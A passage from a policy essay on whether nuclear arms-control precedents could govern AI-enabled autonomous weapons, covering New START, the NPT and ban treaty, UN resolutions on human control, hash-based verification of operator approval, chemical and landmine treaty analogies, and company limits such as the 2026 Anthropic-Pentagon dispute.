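Its checks were thorough. The two sides regularly exchanged data on their forces, promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and took disputes to a joint commission. Before the pandemic, inspectors made 18 visits a year to compare the data with what was at the bases, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026). The negotiators even agreed that inspectors could bring "two rolls of adhesive tape".

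Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In early 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, and both countries then stopped sharing data. The American State Department still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The limits roughly held for almost six years after the last inspections, with satellites and other intelligence as the main check. That is encouraging, although both countries had planned their forces around the limits and may not have wanted to exceed them anyway.

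New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time since 1972. Putin had offered to respect its limits for another year, without verification, and Trump first said this sounded like a good idea. He later turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The United States had already left the treaty on missile defences in 2002. It left the one on medium-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it.

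Both countries can now add warheads without building new missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could put up to 400 more on its land-based missiles and, realistically, 400 to 500 more on its submarines. The United States also has up to 800 weapons available for its bombers. Together these come to between 1,600 and 1,700, more than the treaty's warhead limit. Loading the bombers would take days or weeks, and loading the submarines would take many months. Russia has similar options, and the group thinks both arsenals could nearly double, though it considers a full build-up highly unlikely.

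### A complete ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, goes furthest. It forbids its parties to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It has 75 parties, and another 26 countries have signed it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report. Together, these countries make up just over half the members of the United Nations.

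None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Neither has Germany, where the United States keeps nuclear bombs under a NATO arrangement. Parties must keep their inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in force. A nuclear-armed country that joined would have to destroy its weapons by a deadline under international supervision, but this process has never been used.

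Compliance has been easy so far because the treaty's parties had no nuclear weapons when they joined. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make the weapons less acceptable to everyone else. Its first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Deterrence, the idea that fear of retaliation prevents attacks, is the official reason most nuclear-armed countries give for keeping their weapons, so they and the treaty's parties still disagree about whether it justifies keeping them.

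### The system in 2026

Papperger recommended the nuclear model at an awkward time. New START had expired four and a half months earlier. On 22 May, four weeks before dpa published the interview, the conference that reviews the NPT every few years ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the conference's immediate failure to one sentence, that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on a reference to Iran. Iran rejected this and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the text forward. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia had blocked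 it in 2022 over the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it occupies.

The draft had also become much weaker by then. It had shrunk from 13 pages to eight, and the five nuclear-weapon states, who agreed on little else, had worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals or the role of nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons could reasonably conclude that the five wanted to hold them to their promise not to acquire such weapons while postponing their own disarmament.

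The treaty still legally binds its parties after a failed conference, and inspections continue in most countries. But Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The next review conference is not until 2031.

Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Fox News that morning that "you only need about ten" nuclear weapons, but said deep American cuts would be hard for him. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two countries make deep cuts first, which may make talks on limits a little easier.

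The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal nuclear arms control talks with the United States, with or without China, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). In December the Arms Control Association found there were still no negotiations and called the promised dialogue "woefully insufficient". It noted that the five nuclear-weapon states have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

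### Who may order a launch

No treaty specifies who may order the use of a nuclear weapon, so each country decides for itself. An American president can order a nuclear attack without any other official's agreement. The Soviet Union partly automated its launch process with a system called Perimeter, which could reportedly send launch orders to missiles if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to take the last step.

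Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons as AI spreads through their armed forces. The American nuclear strategy of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop", Papperger's own phrase, for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. France and Britain likewise promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". President Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower statement on 16 November 2024, which affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

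The Biden-Xi statement leaves out the word "informing", which is an important omission. Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged the missile warning of 1983 to be false, had no authority to launch anything. His job was to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way. Software could do that job without breaking the statement, as long as a human leader still made the decision. But that leader might have only minutes and no independent way to check the warning. The American strategy of 2022 and the French and British promise would keep a person in Petrov's job as well as the leader's.

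The UN General Assembly first took up the subject in 2025, in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The resolution covers the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, from warning sensors to launch orders. It "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of this system until all nuclear weapons are gone. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that AI will not initiate a decision to use the weapons. The dangers it lists include automation bias, false outputs and less time to respond.

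Support was broad, but it did not include a single country with nuclear weapons. In the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, the vote on 6 November 2025 was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names the nine opponents:

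- with nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea;
- without them: Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

China, India and Pakistan abstained.

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises the nuclear powers' reasons for these votes. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan wanted the text to cover more risks and to recognise that countries run their nuclear forces differently. Most of these are objections to how the Assembly wrote the rule, or to its writing one at all, so the votes do not mean that the nuclear powers want machines to launch their missiles.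 The opponents may also have feared that even a resolution without legal force would create expectations about their conduct.

Of the nuclear rules, this one most resembles what Papperger asked for, and it is a UN resolution, one of the two routes he suggested. It is also among the weakest, because it is not legally binding, it does not define human control, and nobody can check compliance. An inspector can weigh plutonium or count missiles, but confirming that a human controls a launch would mean examining some of the most secret computers and procedures in the world, and the owner could change the software afterwards.

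Leaders' self-interest probably protects human control better than the resolution does, since few would want a machine to start a nuclear war without them. That motive is weaker for the warnings and recommendations that lead up to a launch order, where AI could save valuable minutes, than for the order itself.

Attempts to write the principle down have made little progress in 2026. The United Nations reports that the first draft at the NPT conference mentioned maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, but that the reference had disappeared by the time the talks failed. In November, Russia, China and the United States were reportedly discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The three presidents met in Shenzhen eight days later.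 The Arms Control Association's list of the main points of their joint statement includes UN reform and oil production but not AI.

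## Whether nuclear-style rules could work for AI weapons

The nuclear rules with the best records depend on features of nuclear weapons. A bomb needs a rare material, governments can count warheads, few countries own any, a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and leaders fear what would follow one. AI weapons share almost none of these features, which is a strong reason not to copy the NPT or New START. These differences matter much less for a rule about who decides to fire, because such a rule does not depend on rare materials or on counting weapons.

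### Plutonium and software

The plutonium for a bomb is hard to make, and guards can lock it in a vault. The equivalent for an autonomous drone is a software file that an engineer can copy onto an ordinary drone in minutes. Inspectors could delete every copy they found at an air base and still miss one on a memory card in an officer's pocket.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that its owners can keep from everyone else. The closest candidate is the advanced chip. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production and depends on machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips to China. Chip controls are even weaker for drones, since some Russian autonomous systems run on a hobbyist computer that costs about $100.

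Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. He concludes that, with enough preparation, checking an AI agreement could become about as manageable as checking nuclear agreements has been. He is mainly concerned with AI development that needs thousands of highly specialised chips, so his approach might work for a treaty on training very large models but would not detect a small tank-recognition program that an army has already trained.

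AI weapons would also be hard to count. New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, whereas Ukraine alone set aside money for 9 million drones in 2026. An undercount of 1% would miss 90,000 of them. Even a perfect count would not show how many could attack without human approval.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. About 40 had armed drones by 2024, and about 30 made or were developing their own, according to Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*. Jürgen Altmann is a German physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985. The NPT could freeze the number of recognised nuclear powers at five because most other countries had no bomb to give up. It is hard to imagine a similar cut-off date for drones. Armed groups also have them, and they don't sign treaties. The Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month of the battle for Mosul, writes Kallenborn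 (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*

### The visible line and the shared fear

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The American economist Thomas Schelling thought that such limits last because they are simple. "None" is easier to agree on and monitor than "a few" or "only small ones". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) likewise puts clear lines first among the conditions that help arms control succeed. An army could break a rule on human approval many times before outsiders noticed, because an attack does the same damage whether a machine or a person chose it.

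Fear of mutual destruction is missing too. Each Cold War superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, which gave both a reason to negotiate. Autonomous drones don't threaten a large country's survival in that way. Horowitz and Kahn describe the value of nuclear weapons as binary, because even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

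They mean this as an objection to the comparison, but it also makes verification less demanding. A neighbour that hides a hundred autonomous drones is hardly more dangerous than before, whereas one hidden nuclear bomb is a grave danger. Inspectors of AI weapons could therefore miss small violations and still be useful, provided they caught large ones.

States cannot copy the accounting of nuclear material or the limits on warheads for AI weapons. They could copy the promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, which doesn't depend on scarce material or on counting weapons. In one respect, that promise would be easier to check for drones, because armies launch them every day and each attack produces data, while a nuclear launch that has never happened leaves no record to examine.

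### The Oppenheimer moment

The best-known case for comparing AI weapons to nuclear weapons comes from a conference that Austria held in Vienna in April 2024. Klare (2024) reports in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation* that it drew more than 1,000 people, including officials from 144 countries, and showed strong support for regulating autonomous weapons but no agreement on how. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, told the conference, "This is the Oppenheimer Moment of our generation", according to The Star's *AI faces its ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ during killer robot arms race* (2024). Dawn's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* reports that the conference's closing summary used the same image.

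Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later argued for international control of them. The comparison with AI weapons is mainly about timing. Governments should agree on limits while a weapon is new, because armies that rely on it will not want to give it up.

Nuclear history supports acting quickly, but it is not encouraging about the result. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some describe a short period around the end of the Second World War when leaders seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. By the time the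 NPT opened for signature in 1968, five countries had nuclear weapons.

Papperger's rule partly avoids that problem because it would apply equally to leading armies and those trying to catch up, though it would still be harder on countries with few trained operators.

In April 2024 Altmann wrote that weapons that search an area for targets did not yet exist, except perhaps for early models in Libya and Ukraine, and that the chance to ban them in advance might last only a few more years. Some Russian designs can now reportedly find and select targets by themselves, so a ban would probably require at least one army to give up a weapon it already has.

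### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Kallenborn, an American analyst, makes a more literal comparison. He argues that an armed drone swarm that moves and selects targets without human control is a weapon of mass destruction, because a large enough swarm could kill any number of people and its software could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. He accepts that such a swarm would kill with ordinary explosives and bullets rather than with disease, poison or radiation.

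A rough calculation illustrates the first reason. Kallenborn puts civilian deaths at Hiroshima at 70,000 to 126,000. If half the drones in a swarm got past the defences and each of those killed one person, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones. At about €3,300 each, roughly what Ukraine pays, they would cost €660 million, which many governments could afford. Launching them would be harder, because they would fill more than 11,000 containers like Rheinmetall's, whereas a single aircraft carried the Hiroshima bomb.

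Human approval would be another obstacle. If an operator took 20 seconds over each target, 100 operators would need more than five and a half hours to approve 100,000 attacks, and any of them could refuse. Without approval, a handful of people could carry out the same attacks as fast as the drones could fly. Kallenborn quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell making the same point, that "you can launch as many as you want". This seems the best argument for linking Papperger's rule to nuclear weapons, because the rule would limit how many people a small group could kill.

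The argument has two weaknesses. Kallenborn himself expects swarms to be a poor strategic deterrent, since guns, jammers, lasers and nets can stop drones, so swarms are unlikely to produce the fear that led to nuclear treaties. AI has also become much better at recognising objects since he wrote in 2020, which weakens his claim that swarms cannot distinguish between targets. But better recognition does not make swarms safe, because software that recognises people by their appearance could also help a government hunt an ethnic group, as Kallenborn warns.

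Classifying these swarms as weapons of mass destruction would have little immediate legal effect. Kallenborn argues that the treaties banning such weapons from orbit and the seabed would then cover the swarms, but neither treaty would restrict a swarm over a city.

### The critics

Horowitz and Kahn's broadest objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a bomb. They want governments to rely on existing standard-setting bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and regard work on an "IAEA for AI" as a distraction. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has proposed such an agency, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

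AI is a general-purpose technology, which is a good argument against controlling all of it like plutonium but a much weaker one against a rule on one military use. Chemistry is also a general-purpose technology, and governments have banned chemical weapons without banning chlorine.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any agreement. They argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while the same AI model can write a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack without any change that an inspector could see. By their own account, the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of their article. They also expect China to cheat, as Germany did after the First World War and the Soviet Union later. They want the United States to deny its rivals chips instead.

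Critics of nuclear-style rules are right that an inspector cannot see what a general-purpose model is for. But counting and capping weapons is only one method of arms control, and the test bans and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections work differently. The critics' account of history is also selective, since Russia and the United States roughly kept to New START's limits for years after inspections stopped. A ban on exporting the best chips would also do little about a drone that runs on a $100 computer.

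*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* defends the nuclear model. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at an American national laboratory, point out that nuclear arms control has the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on checks. They concede that AI has nothing like the physical measurements those checks rely on, and that negotiations may be too slow for a technology that changes so fast. For now they see more promise in confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military AI, than in formal limits.

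Hatz defends the comparison differently, arguing that it is useful even where it fails because it is informative to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a fair defence of research on the subject, but it helps Papperger less because he was proposing rules.

### Two drones that look the same

A nuclear example shows why the missing measurements matter. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missiles but let it keep the SS-25. Inspectors could not tell the two apart from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe the solution, a detector that measured the warheads' neutron emissions, which differed between the two missiles.

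Two drones may differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's approval, and no detector can tell them apart from the outside. An inspector who could read the code might approve a drone, but the army could load a different version the next day. An army could also get around chips that block unauthorised software, like those in phones and game consoles, by replacing the drone's computer. Altmann therefore considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself. He also expects armed forces to reject inspections of their software as far too intrusive.

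### A sealed record of each attack

Altmann and the American physicist Mark Gubrud proposed a way round this in 2013. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, suggest leaving the software alone and checking afterwards whether a person ordered each attack. With the details that Altmann added in 2024, the scheme works like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
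2. A program converts this record into a short code called a hash.
3. A "glass box" at the station stores the hash and the time. The name means that everyone knows how the box works, unlike a black box.
4. The drone records its own actions, such as firing, and a second glass box on board stores a hash of them with the time. The station sends its code to this box by radio.
5. An international organisation regularly collects the hashes, while the army keeps the records themselves.
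6. Months later, when the information no longer helps the enemy, the organisation asks for the records of certain attacks. It calculates their hashes again and compares them with the ones it collected.

The scheme relies on a hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a code of 256 ones and zeros. Changing one pixel of the video changes about half of those digits. There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible codes, so nobody can realistically produce a false record with the same code as the real one. Nobody can reconstruct the video from its code either, so a spy who stole the organisation's whole collection of codes would learn almost nothing. Two codes for each of 9 million drones would take up 576 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

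A loitering munition destroys its glass box when it hits the target, so Altmann proposes that the munition send its data to the control station just before impact and that the station calculate both codes.

Inspectors could detect cheating this way. The hash would no longer match if an army edited a record, and the times would be in the wrong order if a drone fired before the operator gave the command. The records would also show how long the operator looked at each target, which is evidence missing from public accounts of American strikes in Iran.

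Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted states to keep a passage in the UN draft on a "responsible chain of command", meant to ensure that a human can assess whether an attack is legal. A record naming who ordered an attack, and on what information, would be direct evidence that a human could make that assessment.

### What the records would miss

A hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the box stored its code, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. An army could film a soldier pressing a button while the software made the real choice. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command, though they think an army would find the evidence hard to forge. A genuine recording of a soldier who approves everything without thinking would also pass inspection, unless the inspectors judged how the soldier worked.

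Inspectors could check a random sample of attack records instead of every attack. If a fraction *f* of the records show a violation, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* records is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With violations in 1% of the records, 29 checks give a 25% chance and 300 give a 95% chance. If only 0.1% show a violation, 300 checks give a 26% chance. Sampling looks promising because, in the example of the two armies, a chance of just over 25% was needed to deter cheating.

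A cheating army would leave its illegal attacks out of the records. Inspectors could look for gaps, as the IAEA does with plutonium, by comparing the number of drones used with the number of attacks recorded. But many drones never reach a target. Suppose an army uses 100,000 drones in a year and loses 60,000 to jamming, accidents and enemy fire. Inspectors would find it very hard to spot 2,000 secret autonomous attacks among those losses.

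Jamming causes a similar problem for a single attack. If an operator marks a tank and the link then fails, the station still has proof that a person chose the tank, but no data from the last part of the flight, when the drone may have switched to another target. The record therefore can't show whether the army followed the rules.

An army could also keep its autonomous software unused until a major war, and its records would show no violations until then. Gubrud and Altmann reply that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* they add that national intelligence should reveal any programme large enough to be a strategic threat. These arguments are less convincing than they were in 2013, because developers can now train software on recordings of real combat and test much of it in simulations.

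Altmann thinks the scheme would cost little, since armies already record remote-controlled attacks, and that the main obstacle is political. Recent history supports him. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, according to Uppsala University (2026). A government at war could also refuse to hand over its records, so a treaty would have to treat refusal as a violation. Altmann suggests that armies could start without a treaty by giving their hashes to an intermediary they trust. An army accused of letting a machine choose its victims could then produce a record that its critics can check.

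### Features that observers can see

Altmann writes that a ban on all armed drones would be the easiest to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays, guns and the attachment points for weapons under a wing. He accepts that it is too late for such a ban. As a smaller step, he proposes that countries exchange photographs and the sizes of their remote-controlled weapons, let inspectors visit bases and invite observers to exercises. European countries already do much of this for tanks and artillery.

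Visits like these could uncover types of drone that a country had not declared, as well as drones with no radio receiver or fibre-optic cable, which could not receive approval after launch. They could also show the ratio of drones to control stations. An army that practises attacks with 10,000 drones and 50 operators is probably not approving each target separately. Altmann suggests looking for similar signs in combat, such as a swarm splitting into more groups than the available operators could control, or reacting faster than a person can.

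None of this would expose a drone that has a working radio but attacks without using it. Limits on visible features are best at preventing an army from openly organising itself around autonomous attacks, and would do little about a hidden setting that allows them.

### Inspection after an incident

Investigators can also start from a suspicious attack. Kallenborn (2025) recommends this approach in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* and draws on drone forensics, the examination of captured or crashed drones. A wreck may still contain memory chips with the software, the flight path and the last commands. Investigators could check whether the drone could receive commands, and compare its log with radio signals others recorded at the time.

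At best, investigators could show that the drone lost contact with its operator ten minutes before it chose a target. Such evidence would be rare, because a loitering munition usually blows itself up and armies can encrypt or erase its memory. The best evidence would come from drones that failed to explode. Even then, finding software that can select targets would not prove that it selected this one. The same doubt surrounds the Turkish drone in Libya. The wreckage also usually lands on the victim's side, whose government has an interest in what investigators find.

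These methods work better together, because an army that fakes a record risks someone finding a wreck whose log doesn't match it. Even together, they would mainly catch large or careless violations and could not give the kind of assurance that weighing plutonium does.

### Chemical weapons, blinding lasers and landmines

States have also agreed on weapons that are much cheaper and more common than nuclear ones. Three of those treaties draw the line in different ways:

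| Treaty | What makes a weapon illegal | How others check |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | The purpose for which someone makes or keeps a toxic chemical | Declarations, regular inspections and investigations of attacks |
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | A design meant to blind people permanently | No checks |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | A design that lets the victim set the mine off | Yearly reports, optional fact-finding missions and monitoring by campaigners |

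The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states can ban one use of a common technology. It allows chlorine to be used for cleaning drinking water but not in a bomb. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants, and in 2023 it confirmed that the treaty's members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. Any member can also demand an inspection of another at short notice, although none has.

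The OPCW also investigates attacks. In 2023 it concluded that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Syria had joined the treaty in 2013 and promised to give up its chemical weapons. The finding took almost five years and did not by itself punish anyone, but it established who was responsible.

Altmann sees the OPCW as the best model for an organisation that checks human control of weapons. But the OPCW has the advantage that chemicals leave traces in soil, blood and rubble, while a human decision leaves a trace only if the army records it.

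The laser protocol is at the opposite extreme. It bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their development or production. Lasers that measure distance remain legal even if they blind someone by accident. Gubrud and Altmann list the protocol among several agreements that states regularly respect although nobody verifies compliance.

The protocol on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent for a rule without inspections. States adopted it before such lasers were in wide use, and it is part of the CCW, where they are now discussing autonomous weapons. But armies gave up little, since a soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot them instead. Autonomous weapons offer much greater advantages in air defence and when communications are jammed, so states are less likely to follow a rule on them without inspections.

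### Why the landmine treaty comes closest

Of the three, the landmine treaty is closest to a rule that a human must decide. It bans mines set off by a person coming near or touching them, but allows charges that a soldier detonates by command. The American Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, is legal under the treaty if a soldier watches the area and fires it, but illegal if a tripwire sets it off. As with the two drones, the hardware is almost the same in both cases, and fitting a tripwire takes minutes.

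More than 160 countries accepted this rule although nobody could check every Claymore. The parties have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. They have never used the treaty's formal fact-finding missions, and much of the public evidence on compliance comes from the Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by campaigners. Campaigners would find it harder to monitor drones, because outsiders can find minefields and victims more easily than lines of code.

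The treaty also covers only mines aimed at people, so mines that a vehicle sets off remain legal. States could likewise exempt automatic defence against missiles from rules on AI weapons. Gubrud and Altmann would allow such defence under human supervision, but would never let a machine choose to attack a person.

Recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty in Europe are a serious warning about such a rule. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in. Ukraine declared in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, though the treaty has no provision for suspension. A country that is at war when its withdrawal notice period ends must remain in the treaty until the war ends.

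The five countries could have kept charges that a soldier detonates, but they wanted the option of mines that work unattended, because guarding a long border would take more soldiers than they can spare. Armies want drones that need no operator for much the same reason. The withdrawals suggest that a country that feels threatened may abandon a rule on human decisions if its most dangerous neighbour has not accepted it. This supports Papperger's view that the rules have to apply worldwide, and it shows how hard that would be.

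The five governments at least left openly and lawfully. They announced their plans, debated them in parliament and gave the six months' notice the treaty requires, so their neighbours knew what was coming. For AI weapons, six months may be too short. A country could prepare autonomous software while it was still a party and load it onto every drone on the day its notice ran out, but a neighbour might need years to build defences.

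## Who could set the rules

Papperger told dpa that an ethics council or a UN resolution should draw the line on AI in weapons, because companies and individuals cannot. An ethics council can only give advice, and most UN resolutions are only recommendations. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto any resolution that would bind every country.

### Ethics councils

The German Ethics Council has 26 members, half proposed by the government and half by parliament. Its long 2023 opinion on AI covered medicine, schools, public debate and public administration, but not weapons.

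France's defence ethics committee, made up of officers and civilians, published an opinion on autonomous weapons in 2021. It advised France to renounce fully autonomous weapons but accepted weapons in which software makes some decisions within limits a commander sets. The armed forces minister, Florence Parly, had already ruled out fully autonomous weapons in 2019, so the committee was mostly refining existing policy.

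Advisers' proposals can become policy when a government wants them. In 2019, a US advisory board of technology executives and academics proposed five principles for military AI, and the Pentagon adopted them a few months later.

No international council has a comparable role. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025 but limited it to non-military questions.

A council could still help clarify what "final decision" means in Papperger's rule, which doesn't define it. Experts who take no instructions from governments could work out what an operator has to know about a target and how long it takes to learn that. But Papperger was worried about a hostile army, which is the least likely to listen to a panel of ethicists.

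### Two kinds of UN resolution

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto, but the Assembly's resolutions on weapons are recommendations. In November 2023 its disarmament committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, Computer Weekly reported. The committee has approved one every year since. In the 2025 resolution, it warned of an arms race and of weapons reaching armed groups, and asked the CCW's experts to finish their work with a view to negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly then adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's official record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

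The UN already had several resolutions on autonomous weapons when Papperger asked for one. In October 2026 the committee approved another with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has stayed at roughly 160 countries for three years, but the resolutions don't require any army to change anything.

The Security Council can make decisions that every UN member must carry out. A decision needs votes from nine of the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

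Resolution 1540 is the best example of such a decision on weapons. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, soon after the world learned that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. It forbids all countries to help armed groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Countries must also guard dangerous materials, control exports and make it a crime for such groups to try to obtain these weapons. These duties apply even to India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. A committee collects reports from governments but has no inspectors.

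The five permanent members could easily accept resolution 1540 because it limited armed groups rather than their own arsenals. They might accept a similar resolution requiring countries to keep autonomous weapons away from terrorists. But Papperger's rule would restrict their own armies, and their record suggests that at least one would veto it. Four of the five voted against General Assembly resolution 80/23, a nonbinding call for human control of nuclear weapons, and China abstained.

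Most limits on nuclear weapons came from treaties, but dpa does not report that Papperger mentioned any. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, but its negotiators can settle details such as the number of warheads and what inspectors may see. A General Assembly resolution can also start treaty negotiations, as one did in 2016 for the complete ban on nuclear weapons. If Papperger meant that kind of resolution, his proposal is more practical than it sounds.

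### Can companies draw the line?

Companies have tried to set rules for themselves. In 2018 Google DeepMind and about 160 other companies and organisations pledged not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. Most of them had never made weapons, so they gave up little by signing.

Google's employees protested in 2018 against its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced the Maven Smart System. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but other companies took over the work and Maven continued. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles.

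In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, put much greater pressure on a company's limits. Anthropic did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

On 26 February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, gave Anthropic until the next day to agree. He wrote that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement later that day. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's AI was not reliable enough to power them, and he offered to help with research to improve it.

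On paper, the two sides largely agreed about the weapons but disagreed about who should decide. Parnell's position was close to Papperger's, that the decision should not belong to a company. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. That spring one court suspended measures against the company, while another declined to suspend a related measure.

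Its rival OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The contract language OpenAI published bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's AI to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit depends heavily on the government's own rules, and the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive may also change. According to 谭 (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Trump ordered an update in June, due within 90 days, but the government had not published it by late September.

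Anthropic's limits also allowed much military work. American forces used its chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report summarised in InternetUA's *РФ і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026). If people approved those targets, this use did not break Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons.

A company can set limits on its own weapons, though Papperger is right that it cannot set them for everyone, since a determined customer can go to a competitor. Rheinmetall could promise in its contracts never to supply a weapon that attacks without approval, or build the approval step into hardware that an army would find hard to remove. Rheinmetall may have more leverage than Anthropic did, because an army can replace a software supplier faster than a main source of ammunition.

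### The September report

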